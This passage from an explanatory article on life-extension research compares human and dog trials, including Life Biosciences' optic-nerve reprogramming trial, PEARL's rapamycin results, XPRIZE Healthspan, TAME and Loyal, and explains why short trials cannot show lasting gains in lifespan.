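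In January 2026, American regulators cleared Life Biosciences to run the first human trial, in people with glaucoma or one other disease of the optic nerve. A virus carries three of the genes into the eye, and an antibiotic switches them on. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small, fairly isolated and easy to examine. Treating the whole body would be much riskier, since a cell that reverts too far can become cancerous. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a 2025 paper whose authors include an expert on cancer cells, doubts that anyone can strike the right balance throughout the body.

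Other trials use different measures of success, which limit what they can prove:

| Trial | Main measure | What success would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Life Biosciences: reprogramming in the eye | Safety, with vision also tested | People can tolerate reprogramming in one tissue |
| PEARL: rapamycin in healthy adults | Abdominal fat after 48 weeks | The drug changes one marker of health |
| XPRIZE Healthspan: competing therapies | Muscle, brain and immune function within a year | Older people can regain lost abilities |
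| TAME: metformin, a diabetes drug | Age-related diseases and deaths over about six years | One drug delays several diseases at once |
| Loyal: a daily pill for older dogs | Survival | The drug lengthens dogs' lives |

The PEARL trial of rapamycin reported its results in 2025. The drug had no significant effect on abdominal fat, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle. The XPRIZE Healthspan competition, whose semifinalists Fortune (2025) describes, should have a winner by 2030. One team is testing GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. The organizers of TAME, a proposed trial of metformin, want to enroll 3,000 people, but they spent the decade after regulators accepted the idea in 2015 looking for money.

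An impressive result in the XPRIZE competition would improve many lives, but it wouldn't show that anyone would live longer. A person can become stronger and sharper at 75 and still die at 84. De Grey would object that frail people die sooner, so lasting improvements in health should also postpone death. That seems likely, but a one-year trial can't show how long an improvement lasts.

Even death counts can be misleading in a trial of ordinary length. Suppose two drugs were given to people of 70 in the example at the start of this section. One immediately cuts the risk of death by 20% at every age. The other leaves the risk unchanged at first but slows its rise from 10% a year to 5%. After six years, the first drug would look better, having prevented about 20% of deaths compared with about 14% for the second. But the first would add about two years to a typical life, and the second almost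 six. To tell the drugs apart, researchers would have to follow the same people for a decade or more to see whether the benefit kept growing.

Life-extension drugs can be tested more quickly in dogs than in people, because dogs age several times faster. Loyal has enrolled about 1,300 dogs in a trial and can measure their survival directly within a few years. Success would be the first good evidence that a drug can lengthen the lives of large animals living in ordinary homes, though a drug that works in dogs may still do little for people, who already live six times as long.
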